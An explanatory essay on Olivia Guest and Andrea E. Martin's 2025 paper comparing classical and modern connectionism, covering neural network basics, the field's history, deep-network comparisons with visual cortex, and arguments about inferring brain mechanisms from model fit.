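# Olivia Guest and Andrea E. Martin's "A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism"

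## Connectionism before and after 2010

*A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, a 2025 theoretical note in *Psychological Review*, compares two ways of using artificial neural networks to study the mind. Olivia Guest and Andrea E. Martin call them classical connectionism (roughly before 2010) and modern connectionism (after 2010). Guest works in the Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and Martin works in a group on language and computation in neural systems at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. Both also belong to Radboud's Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition, and Behaviour.

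Connectionism is the framework in cognitive science that explains intelligence through the interaction of many simple processing units. Its models are artificial neural networks, in which weighted connections link the units. The units stand in for neurons and the weights for the synapses between them. The likeness is loose because most models leave out the different kinds of neuron and the effects of hormones and neurotransmitters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out.

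### How a network computes and learns

Every unit has an activation, which is a number, and every connection has a weight. A positive weight lets one unit excite another, and a negative weight lets it inhibit the other. A unit's net input is the sum of its incoming activations, each multiplied by the weight on its connection. Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, write this as netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ and the unit's new activation as aᵢ = F(netᵢ), where F is the activation function. The simplest F is a threshold, which sets the activation to 1 if the net input reaches a fixed value and to 0 otherwise.

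Units usually come in layers. Input units take in the data, output units give the result, and any layers between them are called "hidden". A deep network has several hidden layers.

Hidden units let a network compute functions such as exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In a small example, the network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, A and B. A fires if x1 + x2 is at least 1, and B fires if x1 + x2 is at least 2. The output unit has a weight of +1 from A and −1 from B, and fires if A − B is at least 1.

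| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing fires when both inputs are off. When either input is on alone, only A fires, which turns the output on. When both are on, B also fires and cancels A's effect on the output.

No single threshold unit can do this without the hidden pair. A unit with weights w1 and w2 and threshold θ must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ is above 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w1 and w2 are each at least θ. But then w1 + w2 is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

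A person chose the weights in this example. A learning algorithm has to find them from training data, and the standard algorithm is backpropagation. It starts from random weights, presents an input, compares the output with the target, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It uses the slope of the activation function to calculate how a small change in a weight would affect the error, so it needs a smooth function in place of the hard threshold. The usual choice was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 whose slope at activation a is a(1 − a).

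Suppose an output unit has activation 0.6 and should have 1. The gap is 0.4, the slope is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and their product, 0.096, is the unit's error term. The algorithm changes each incoming weight by this error term times the activation of the sending unit times a small constant, the learning rate. Hidden units have no targets, so the algorithm calculates their error terms from those of the units they feed. A hidden unit with activation 0.5 (slope 0.25) and a weight of 2 to that output has an error term of 0.096 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.048. With more layers, the algorithm repeats this calculation backwards through the network.

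### From Hartley to Parallel Distributed Processing

The age of connectionism depends on what counts as connectionism. Guest and Martin open with a passage from Margaret Boden, a historian of cognitive science, who dates its conception to the 1740s, when David Hartley proposed that thinking rests on associative mechanisms in the brain. Boden calls this early form "merely biologized introspection". Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts formalized neural networks in 1943. They described simplified neurons with binary outputs and proved that networks of them can in principle compute any logical function. The exclusive-or network above is a network of this kind.

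In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt added learning with his perceptron, which had an input layer, an output layer and a rule for adjusting the weights between them. He proved that the rule would find the right weights for any task that such a two-layer network could do. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how limited that set of tasks was. It excludes exclusive-or, for example. Researchers were left with powerful multilayer networks that they had to wire by hand and weaker networks that they could train, as LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* describes.

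Interest and funding declined. Many people took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed, but Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, that he and Minsky had demonstrated "something much less than this". They had found serious limits in one class of network and had misleadingly suggested that this class was central to connectionism. During the 1970s, most cognitive psychologists thought of the mind as a digital computer that processes symbols one step at a time.

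Researchers call a slump of this kind an AI winter and the boom on either side of it a summer. A summer brings enthusiasm, money and large promises, and a winter follows when the methods fall short of those promises. Connectionism has gone through this cycle more than once. Guest and Martin argue that the cycle need not repeat, and they quote a remark from 1989 about an "explosive infatuation" with an old idea that had come back into fashion.

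That infatuation owed a good deal to the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). Rumelhart and McClelland gave the definition that Guest and Martin still use: "intelligence emerges from the interactions of large numbers of simple processing units". They added that the notion "has come and gone before". Their research group began meeting in San Diego in January 1982, planning to finish a book in about six months, and included people trained in physics, neuroscience and molecular biology as well as psychology.

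Part of their case was that the brain must do a great deal of processing in parallel, because neurons are slow and noisy, yet people understand speech and recognise objects almost at once. A Cray supercomputer of the day could do some 100 million multiplications a second but showed no natural intelligence. The group also had backpropagation, which Rosenblatt had lacked. Several researchers had discovered it independently, and in a 1986 paper David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how useful it was for training hidden units.

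The book grew out of an earlier model, which is a good guide to what these researchers wanted from a network. James McClelland and Rumelhart published the interactive activation model in 1981 to explain why people recognise a letter more accurately inside a word than alone or in a random string. Gerald Reicher had ruled out the obvious explanation, guessing, in a 1969 experiment. He flashed up a string such as WOOD, covered it with a pattern, and asked whether the third letter had been O or R. Both choices make a word (WOOD or WORD), so a preference for real words wouldn't help. Readers were still more accurate with words. The advantage also held for pronounceable non-words such as SPET, which suggested that readers apply rules about English spelling.

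The model has three levels of units, for letter features, letters and words. Each of the four letter positions has a unit for every letter of the alphabet, and each of the 1,179 four-letter words in the set has its own unit. A unit excites the units it is consistent with on the level above and inhibits those it is inconsistent with, so W in first position excites WEED and inhibits SEED and FEED. Competing word units inhibit each other, and active word units also excite the units for their own letters on the level below. To run a trial, the modellers fixed the feature units to represent a string and let activation spread step by step.

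The simulation reproduced the advantage for both words and SPET. As Thomas and McClelland explain, SPET partly activates SPAT, SPIT and SPOT, which each share three letters with it, and all three send excitation back to P. XPQJ resembles no word, so its P receives no such excitation. The model represents no spelling rules, so behaviour that seems to require rules can come from the combined activation of partly matching words, and readers can see how by tracing the activation up and down the levels. McClelland and Rumelhart set the connections by hand, so the simulation shows that such a mechanism is enough to produce the effect, but not that people's brains contain one.

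The argument about rules intensified when it reached grammar. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the 1986 volumes, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn the base form of a verb into its past tense. The network had no list of words, no rules and no hidden units. Partway through training it produced errors like "broked", much as children do, and later it corrected them. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network handled some new regular verbs badly. In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected more broadly that networks could not account for the structure of thought. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won the past-tense debate, but judged that the model's core ideas had spread through much of the study of language.

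### Graphics processors and large datasets

The networks of the 1980s and 1990s typically had three layers, and for many years they did not scale up to real photographs or ordinary text. One reason was the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a slope at every layer, and the slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25. Over five layers, these slopes shrink the signal to less than a thousandth of its size, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn unless large weights compensate.

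Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks really failed or just needed more training time. They used plain backpropagation, which they called "the ancient algorithm", and ran it on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip for drawing images that does many small calculations at once. The GPU was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They stretched, rotated and warped every training image before each pass through the set, so the network rarely received the same image twice.

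The best of their five networks had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. It got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.39% and 0.40% for the best earlier methods. The method matters more than the margin of four or five digits, because the earlier records had needed more complicated techniques. Training took 114.5 hours. It would have taken about half a year on an ordinary processor, which largely explains why nobody had tried.

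Two years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) changed computer vision with the result they reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. The competition counted an error only if the right label was missing from an entry's five best guesses.

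The network had 60 million weights in eight learned layers, and took five to six days to train on two GPUs. Five of the layers were convolutional, which means they apply the same small feature detectors at every position in the image and so need far fewer weights. The three researchers also replaced the sigmoid with a function that is 0 for negative sums and rises in a straight line for positive ones. This function does not flatten out as the sum grows, and networks that used it trained several times faster. In a later prologue to the paper, the researchers attributed the disappointment of the 1980s to too little labelled data and far too little computation.

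Guest and Martin cite both results to explain why they chose 2010 as the dividing line. The date is approximate, and Thomas and McClelland date the start of the age of deep networks to the mid-2000s. A connectionist of 1986 would have been familiar with the units and basic learning algorithm of these networks, but not with their scale.

### Comparing deep networks with brains

Neuroscientists soon used the new networks to predict responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Existing models predicted these responses poorly. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of monkeys in response to 5,760 images of animals, boats, faces and other objects. They ran the same images through thousands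 of candidate networks. Networks that were better at naming the objects also tended to be better at predicting the recordings. The correlation was 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among those they had optimised for the naming task.

So they built a network that recognised objects about as well as people do, without using any brain data to build it. For each IT site, they then fitted a weighted sum of the network's outputs to the recorded responses to some images, and tested the prediction on new images. The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the variation in responses that was not noise) at the IT sites, nearly double the figure for the best comparison model. Good categorisation alone could not explain the match, because a hypothetical model given every object's correct category predicted the recordings less well.

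Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with brain scans from people and cell recordings from monkeys. They measured how much the responses to each pair of images differed in the brain and in the model, then compared the two sets of differences, rather than fitting a prediction for each site. Models that had learned without category labels failed to group human faces with animal faces, or to separate living from non-living things, as IT does. The 2012 ImageNet network came closest, but it fully explained the human data only after they recombined its features to sharpen the divisions between animate and inanimate things and between faces and bodies.

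## Guest and Martin's earlier argument about inferring from networks to minds, 2021 to 2024

Deep networks fitted recordings from the IT cortex well, and for several years before 2025 Guest and Martin worked on what such a fit reveals about the brain. They wrote together about modelling in 2021 and about logical inference in 2023, and Guest wrote alone in 2024 about what makes a theory good. In the abstract of the 2025 paper's preprint, Guest and Martin say that it builds on their 2023 argument and uses techniques from Guest's 2024 work.

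### From framework to data

Guest and Martin (2021) argue in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science* that psychologists undervalue computational models. To build a model, a researcher has to analyse and spell out intuitions that would otherwise go unexamined. They call this "open theory" and divide the route between a theory and its data into stages. The last column of the table shows these stages for the interactive activation model of letter recognition.

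| Stage | What it contains | Interactive activation model |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | General commitments that no single study can test | Connectionism |
| Theory | A proposal about causes | Letters and words excite each other during reading |
| Specification | The theory's core assumptions, stated exactly | Three levels of units, their connections and the activation rule |
| Implementation | Working code, with some incidental choices | The program and its programming language |
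| Hypothesis | A narrow, testable statement | Readers identify the P in SPET better than the P in XPQJ |
| Data | Observations | Readers' choices between two letters |

On the way down, each stage limits the next so that, for example, code that breaks the specification does not test the theory. On the way up, a researcher who gets a surprising result goes back to find the stage at fault. If an incidental choice in the code turns out to drive the prediction, that choice belongs in the specification.

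Guest and Martin call the whole route a path function because the result depends on the steps in between. In *Model Evaluation*, a lecture that covers the 2021 paper, Bramley explains the term with a journey. The distance from Delhi to Lucknow depends only on the two cities, but the travel time also depends on the route and the means of transport.

Guest and Martin's own example is an offer of two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. The 18-inch pizza has an area of about 254 square inches (81π), which is 12.5% more than the combined 226 square inches (72π) of the two smaller ones. The offer sounds generous because of an unstated, mistaken theory that the number of pizzas measures the amount of pizza. Someone surprised by the pizzas' weights could trace the surprise to that theory and replace the theory with one about area. Without the stages in between, as Bramley puts it,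 a researcher can only discard the theory or ignore the result.

Oude Maatman (2025), however, argues in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* that formal models aid thinking but cannot solve what he takes to be psychology's main theoretical problem, underdetermination, which means that the data never fully settle which theory to believe. Formalising a weak theory does not automatically make it stronger, and he warns that models without good verbal theorising behind them could make matters worse. The pizza example supports him to some extent. The formula "amount equals number of pizzas" is as precise as the one for area, but people reject it because they already know what they want to measure.

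### Criteria for a good theory

Scientists decide which theories to pursue, criticise or abandon, but they seldom state the rules they use. A metatheoretical calculus is a formal or partly formal description of those rules. In *What Makes a Good Theory*, Guest (2024) says it can be written as logic, set theory, diagrams or ordinary prose. She intends it as a model of how scientists judge theories, one they can inspect and revise, and she rejects automating that judgement.

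Guest's sample calculus treats each publication as a separate theory. Theories belong to families, families belong to fields, and arrows show which theory descends from which. If researchers change a claim after a failed test, the revised version counts as a new theory beside the old one, so a critic can specify which of the two is at fault.

Guest groups the criteria for judging theories into four categories. Metaphysical commitment covers what a theory takes for granted and what causes it proposes. For example, a theory of human memory assumes that memory exists. Discursive survival concerns whether other researchers can understand the theory and whether it withstands their scrutiny. The word "neuron" is one of her examples of poor clarity, because it can mean a cell or a unit in an artificial network. Empirical interface covers how observations bear on the theory, including which results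 would strengthen or weaken it. Minimising harm covers a theory's history and its effects on people. Here Guest discusses eugenics and Margaret Masterman, a pioneer of machine translation whose ideas became widely used without credit to her.

Fit to data comes under only one of these headings. Guest compares relying on it alone to judging a home by its number of bricks, in which case a large enough pile of bricks would rate higher than a house. The comparison is fair, but she leaves each scientist to choose the criteria and decide how much weight to give each, including fit. Two scientists who choose or weigh them differently could therefore disagree indefinitely. Levenstein, De Santo and colleagues (2024), in *The Problem-Ladenness of Theory*, come closer to a common standard by treating a theory's virtues as rules of thumb for estimating how much it contributes to a field's knowledge.

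### From fitting the data to doing what people do

Fit has a central place in cognitive computational neuroscience, the field that tries to explain cognition and brain activity with models that perform tasks. The field's reasoning from fit is the subject of Guest and Martin's *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). They reduce it to two statements:

- P: the model correlates with human behavioural or brain data.
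- Q: the model does what humans do.

The argument they find in the literature has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". This form, called modus ponens, is valid, which means the conclusion must be true if both premises are.

One of their examples comes from a 2015 paper on networks and brain scans, in which Ramakrishnan and colleagues described such models as "a suitable computational basis for visual processing in the brain". Guest and Martin reconstruct the reasoning like this: if networks correlate with brain scans, they are a suitable computational basis for the brain; they do correlate; therefore they are a suitable basis.

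Guest and Martin also quote Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, who wrote that their adjusted network "fully explains our IT data". In statistics, a model explains data when its predictions account for the variation in them, and the sentence is reasonable if it means only that. Guest and Martin object that the field uses "explain" both for a correlation and for an account of why something happens.

A third sentence comes from classical connectionism. Rogers and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the match between their model and human performance suggests that its representations and processes "may provide a good analog" to those in people. Guest and Martin quote this sentence twice, first as an example of a strong claim and later as an example of careful wording, so the strength of such claims depends largely on how one reads them. None of the three sentences states the premise "if P then Q". Guest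 and Martin supply it, and they doubt that anyone explicitly believes it about something as complex as the brain. They argue that a reader needs it, or something like it, to get from the correlation to the conclusion. They support this with quotations but do not count how often researchers draw the inference.

Guest and Martin are willing to defend the reverse premise, "if Q then P". A model that does what people do, by the same means, should produce data like theirs. A good fit is therefore necessary for a good model, but it is not sufficient, because a model can fit for other reasons. With this premise, the argument becomes "if Q then P; P; therefore Q", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, a wet street does not prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

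### Failures that do not count

Anyone who accepts "if P then Q" must also accept that if Q is false, P is false. Guest and Martin use adversarial images to test whether the field reasons this way. Researchers make these images by changing a picture's pixels in ways that people don't notice but that mislead a network. For example, a network can label a photograph a gibbon when any person would see a panda, which shows that the network is not doing what people do.

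The field's supposed premise therefore implies that the network cannot correlate with human data. But researchers have already measured the correlation, so P is true while Q is false, which refutes the premise. Guest and Martin observe that researchers count a good fit in a network's favour but do not take the failure as evidence that networks are the wrong kind of model. They usually conclude that the network needs different training or a different design, and some look for something human-like in the errors. Researchers are similarly unconcerned when a network has superhuman memory.

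Under the defensible premise, "if Q then P", failures are stronger evidence than successes. If a model that does what people do must match their data, then a mismatch shows that the model does not do what they do. In real experiments, a mismatch is less conclusive. Oude Maatman points out that every experiment tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the measurements, the design and the absence of unknown influences. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. A researcher may therefore have good grounds to blame the training images and keep the model. But successes depend on such assumptions too. Oude Maatman argues that if one of them is false, the result is uninformative whether or not the prediction came true, so researchers can't reasonably raise these doubts only when a network does badly.

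### Clocks and networks with the same behaviour

P does not guarantee Q mainly because of multiple realizability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same input-output behaviour. Guest and Martin ask the reader to imagine two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and both show the right time, one containing clockwork and the other a microchip. The clocks have the same functional role, but you could not learn how the gears in one work by opening the other.

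The clocks also show how an argument from analogy can go wrong. Digital and clockwork clocks both display the time, but it doesn't follow that digital clocks need winding because clockwork ones do. Guest and Martin see the same structure in the argument that, because networks and brains both correlate with brain scans, networks contain the biological mechanisms of cognition. They trace this kind of inference partly to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The test can show that a machine plays the role of a human speaker, but not how it does so.

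Artificial networks can differ in the same way. A second network can also compute exclusive-or, with hidden units D and E in place of the earlier network's A and B. D fires if x1 − x2 is at least 1, E fires if x2 − x1 is at least 1, and the output unit fires if either does.

| x1 | x2 | First network (A, B) | Second network (D, E) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
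| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network in effect counts how many inputs are on. Its hidden units respond identically to the two middle rows of the table, where only one input is on, so their response does not show which one it is. The second network's hidden units do distinguish those two rows, but they respond identically when both inputs are off and when both are on. The table covers every possible input, so no further test of behaviour could tell the networks apart.

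Examining the hidden units could tell the two networks apart. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's pairwise comparison can be applied here too, by counting the hidden units that change between two inputs. In the first network, two units change between "both off" and "both on", and none change between the two single-input cases. In the second network, these numbers are reversed. In both networks, one unit changes for each of the other four pairs. Across all six pairs, the correlation between the two networks' counts is −1, although their outputs are identical.

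Brain recordings therefore provide a harder test than behaviour. The clock example understates this because a person sees the clocks only from outside. Guest and Martin reply that recordings are still data, which can support or undermine a mechanism only after somebody has proposed it. A network with internal patterns like the brain's has passed a test that the second exclusive-or network would fail if compared with the first, but other mechanisms might pass it too.

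### The reply from probability

Scientists usually treat a good fit as evidence that makes a conclusion more probable, rather than claiming to deduce the conclusion from it. Such evidence can be strong even when the argument is deductively invalid. For example, a doctor who infers measles from a rash is affirming the consequent, but the diagnosis is often correct.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often a network would fit without sharing the brain's mechanism. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers that are not Guest and Martin's, that a network has a 0.1 probability of sharing the mechanism before anyone checks the fit, and that a network that shares it has a 0.9 probability of fitting well. Of 1,000 such networks, 100 share the mechanism and 90 of those fit well.

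If the other 900 each have a 0.6 chance of fitting, 540 of them fit as well. Only 90 of the 630 networks that fit then share the mechanism, so a fit is weak evidence, raising the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.1 to about 0.14. If the other 900 each have only a 0.05 chance, 45 of them fit. Then 90 of the 135 networks that fit share the mechanism, so the same fit is fairly strong evidence, raising the probability to about 0.67.

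Thinking in probabilities does not justify treating failures leniently, though, because if a good fit raises the probability that a network shares the mechanism, a bad fit must lower it. In the first case, 370 of the 1,000 networks fit badly and only 10 of these share the mechanism, so a bad fit lowers the probability from 0.1 to about 0.03.

Guest and Martin anticipate part of this reply. They say in a footnote that they do not recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems, and that they use logic to capture the arguments as they read them. They also accept that a word such as "may" can make the argument probabilistic, but warn that readers of ordinary prose can still draw the fallacious conclusion.

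They follow the philosopher John Norton on induction, who holds that an inductive inference is justified by facts about its subject matter rather than by its form. For example, we can infer the melting point of a chemical element from one sample because elements are uniform, but we can't do the same for wax because waxes vary in composition. The calculation above agrees well with this view, since the fact that would justify a conclusion about the brain is the rate at which other mechanisms fit.

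Guest and Martin go too far when they add that probabilistic inference is "subject to the same constraints" as deductive inference. A probabilistic argument requires only that a good fit be more likely when the model shares the mechanism than when it does not, so "if P then Q" need not be true. The premise they defend, "if Q then P", is enough to make a good fit evidence of a shared mechanism, unless it was already settled whether the model shares the mechanism or the model was bound to fit anyway. The charge of fallacy therefore applies to a researcher who presents a correlation as proof, but not to one who says that it modestly supports a model.

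Guest and Martin recommend abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which they acknowledge has the same deductively invalid form as affirming the consequent. They recommend it only when researchers have good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that cognitive computational neuroscience does not have them yet. This is a better objection than the fallacy because it concerns how well the alternatives fit, which is the number that decided the calculation.

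Multiple realizability establishes that other mechanisms could fit, but not how many do. Comparisons between models give some idea of how many. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had to adjust even their best network, so a close match was not easy to get. But they could only test models that somebody had built, and Oude Maatman stresses that the alternatives include theories that nobody has identified. He adds that precise predictions reduce the problem. Many theories predict a positive correlation between two variables, but far fewer predict its exact size.

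## What the 2025 paper claims

Guest and Martin's 2023 argument concerned one inference, from a good fit to a claim about the mind. In 2025, they ask what researchers want from a network and whether that has changed. They study networks both as scientific instruments, meaning computational models of the brain and behaviour, and as "emergent arbiters of the zeitgeist", meaning an influence on what cognitive scientists believe.

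Guest and Martin set aside engineering uses of neural networks, such as the face recognition that unlocks a smartphone. A phone maker needs a network that accepts the owner and rejects everyone else, even if it doesn't recognise faces the way people do. That similarity matters a great deal to a psychologist who uses the same network as a model of face perception. The distinction is therefore between uses, and one network can have both kinds. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built a network to classify photographs, and two years later Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared it with the IT cortex.

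Guest and Martin also point out that private industry funds some of the science and that many models have proprietary code and training data, which they say creates conflicts of interest. The secrecy also hinders research, because a scientist who can see only a model's outputs cannot examine its hidden units, and examining them is the only way to tell the two exclusive-or networks apart. The funding is a reason to examine results more carefully, but it does not show that any particular result is wrong.

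### What researchers want from a model

Guest and Martin call connectionism before about 2010 classical (C) and connectionism since then modern (M). They chose the date because that is when deep networks became practical for many scientists, who began to use them as models of the brain. Both kinds fit the 1986 definition of connectionism, since a deep network is still a large number of simple interacting units. The two differ in what researchers do with the networks, and Guest and Martin list these differences in a table of "perhaps contradictory" claims and commitments.

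The table begins with goals. For C, it quotes McClelland (2009), in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, who describes models as "tools for exploring the implications of ideas". His own first model is a good example. Psychologists in the 1970s often assumed that the mind works through a task in separate stages, each finishing before the next begins. If so, delays at different stages should add up. For example, if a blurred word adds 30 milliseconds and an awkward response adds 50, the two together should add 80. Researchers treated additive delays as evidence for separate stages.

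McClelland wondered what would happen if information flowed continuously from one stage to the next. He submitted the idea to *Psychological Review* in 1975, but the reviewers could not really understand it, and the editor urged him to build a simulation. In the resulting model, the activation a of each unit changes at the rate da/dt = k(v − a), where v is the weighted sum of activations from the level below and k is the speed of that level. The activation approaches v, slowing as the gap closes. Although all levels are active at once, slowing two of them still generally produced additive delays, so additive delays do not show that the stages are separate. McClelland learned this from the model without fitting it to any data.

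For M, the table equates understanding with prediction. It quotes Josh McDermott, who models hearing with deep networks and said in a 2021 article that his science aims to "predict what systems are going to do". It also quotes Jonas Kubilius, who wrote in 2018 that understanding a phenomenon means "first and foremost" that we can predict all the explainable variance in the data. He added that this must hold for any input the model is supposed to cover.

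Kubilius's standard is demanding. Yamins and colleagues' network got only about halfway to meeting it at their IT sites. A model of how people recognise objects would also have to handle adversarial images if its domain includes them, so researchers who accept the standard cannot dismiss errors such as a network labelling a panda a gibbon.

However, even perfect prediction of every output can leave the mechanism unknown, as it does for the two exclusive-or networks. Kubilius's "first and foremost" may allow a further step after prediction. McClelland's goal has the opposite weakness, because we can learn from a model what an idea implies even if the idea is false of people.

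### How well the quotations represent the two sides

McClelland held the view that the table attributes to him, but Guest and Martin quote only the half of his sentence that says a good fit never shows that a model is "the true explanation for the observed data". He goes on to say that a poor fit does not necessarily show that the model's core principles are wrong. That is close to the leniency towards failure that Guest and Martin criticised in 2023. However, McClelland asks for care in interpreting both successes and failures, whereas they complained that researchers count only the successes.

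McClelland also says that his advice applies equally to all kinds of cognitive modelling, and his paper discusses Bayesian and symbolic models alongside networks. His statement is therefore good evidence of what a leading connectionist believed in 2009, but weaker evidence of anything specific to connectionism.

The evidence for M's goal is weaker. Two quotations can show that some researchers put prediction first, but not how many do. In 2023, however, Guest and Martin themselves took their description of the field's aim from Kietzmann and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that it seeks "mechanistic explanations" of how the nervous system supports cognition. They also quoted Truzzi and Cusack, who wrote in 2020 that knowing how similar a model is to the brain is not enough and that "we also need to know why". All of these researchers were writing in the M period about the same kind of work.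 A fairer description of M might be that its researchers disagree about whether prediction is the goal or a step towards it.

### Questions and mechanisms

The table's next row concerns questions. The question for C is whether connectionist principles can give rise to behaviour, brain data or cognitive capacities like those of people. The past-tense network, which made childlike errors without explicit rules, fits this description well.

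*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, quotes a question typical of recent work. Schrimpf and colleagues asked in 2021 whether deep networks could let us "reverse-engineer" the brain mechanisms of higher human cognition. They began with networks that already performed well and asked what these might reveal about the brain, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland had begun with a principle and tested what it could produce.

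Guest and Martin's abstract lists mechanisms as another difference between classical and modern connectionism. In their 2023 paper, they explain why mechanisms in deep networks worry them. They ask which property of a deep network is supposed to explain the brain, and consider the answer that both transform their input nonlinearly, meaning that the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs. They reply that this must be true of the brain, but it is true of everything the brain does, so it does not explain what the brain computes or how.

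The interactive activation model offers much more, since it identifies the particular units and connections responsible for the SPET result. Deep networks can also support specific proposals. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found that networks trained without category labels failed to group faces as IT does, which suggests that something about learning categories matters. This is a modest causal claim that further experiments can test.

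### The universal approximation theorem

A mathematical result makes the worry about mechanisms more precise. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with a single hidden layer are universal approximators. This means that for any continuous function f, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any margin of error ε > 0, some such network has an output g(x) that differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in K.

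*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) writes this output as g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b). Here A holds the weights into the hidden units, b shifts their thresholds, and C holds the weights to the output. The activation function σ can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial, such as the sigmoid.

For example, a network can approximate x² for inputs between 0 and 1 with nine hidden threshold units. The first unit fires when x² reaches 0.1 (at x ≈ 0.316), the second when it reaches 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. The output starts at 0.05, and each unit that fires adds 0.1.

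| x | x² | Hidden units firing | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The output is a staircase that stays within 0.05 of the curve. With 99 units and steps of 0.01, the largest error would be 0.005. Very steep sigmoids behave almost like these thresholds, and a similar construction works for other continuous curves.

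The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that backpropagation will find them, and it sets no limit on how many units the network may need. It also covers only inputs inside K. At x = 2, the nine-unit network still gives 0.95, although x² is 4. *Why machines will still not rule the world* adds that the theorem assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and expresses doubt that there is one for intelligent behaviour.

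The theorem implies that some network can reproduce people's behaviour in a task if that behaviour is a continuous function of the input. Some network could also reproduce behaviour that no person has ever shown, so finding a network that matches people's behaviour is uninformative for a psychologist. Dominic Massaro similarly objected in 1988 that a single connectionist model can simulate results that imply "mutually exclusive psychological processes". In the same passage, which Guest and Martin quoted in 2023, he concluded that results consistent with such a model are not evidence for it.

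The 2025 paper also discusses claims about universal approximation, and in the acknowledgements Guest and Martin thank Leonidas Doumas and Iris van Rooij for discussing these claims. Guest and colleagues cite the paper's preprint for the view that deep networks in neuroscience do "something more akin to function approximation", which they contrast with analysing a cognitive capacity into its parts.

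The objection is strong against a large network that researchers fit directly to human data, because such a network might have fitted almost anything. It is weaker when something restricts the network. The past-tense network had no hidden units, so the theorem does not apply to it. Yamins and colleagues used no brain data to build their network, and the theorem does not guarantee that learning to name boats and animals will produce features that predict the responses of cells in a monkey's brain.

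### A practice at odds with its principles

Guest and Martin mainly argue that researchers often fail to follow their own arguments to the end. They call the result a "paradoxical praxis", a way of working that contradicts itself. They criticize both advocates and critics of networks for this, and say that both can take defensive positions too far. They write a field's commitments down in logic, as they did with P and Q in 2023, and check whether its members accept everything that follows from them.

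*Modern Alchemy* applies the same method to reverse engineering and illustrates the supposed contradiction with two historical cases. European potters spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, and an alchemist in Saxony made true porcelain in 1708. They could test a sample by comparing properties such as whiteness and translucency with those of the original, and each match was a reason for more confidence.

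Soviet-bloc engineers who copied IBM's System/360 computers judged their machines by a different test, which was whether they could run IBM's programs. The parts inside did not have to match. The first of these machines appeared in 1971, and one model, the ES-1040, had a combination of features found in no single IBM model.

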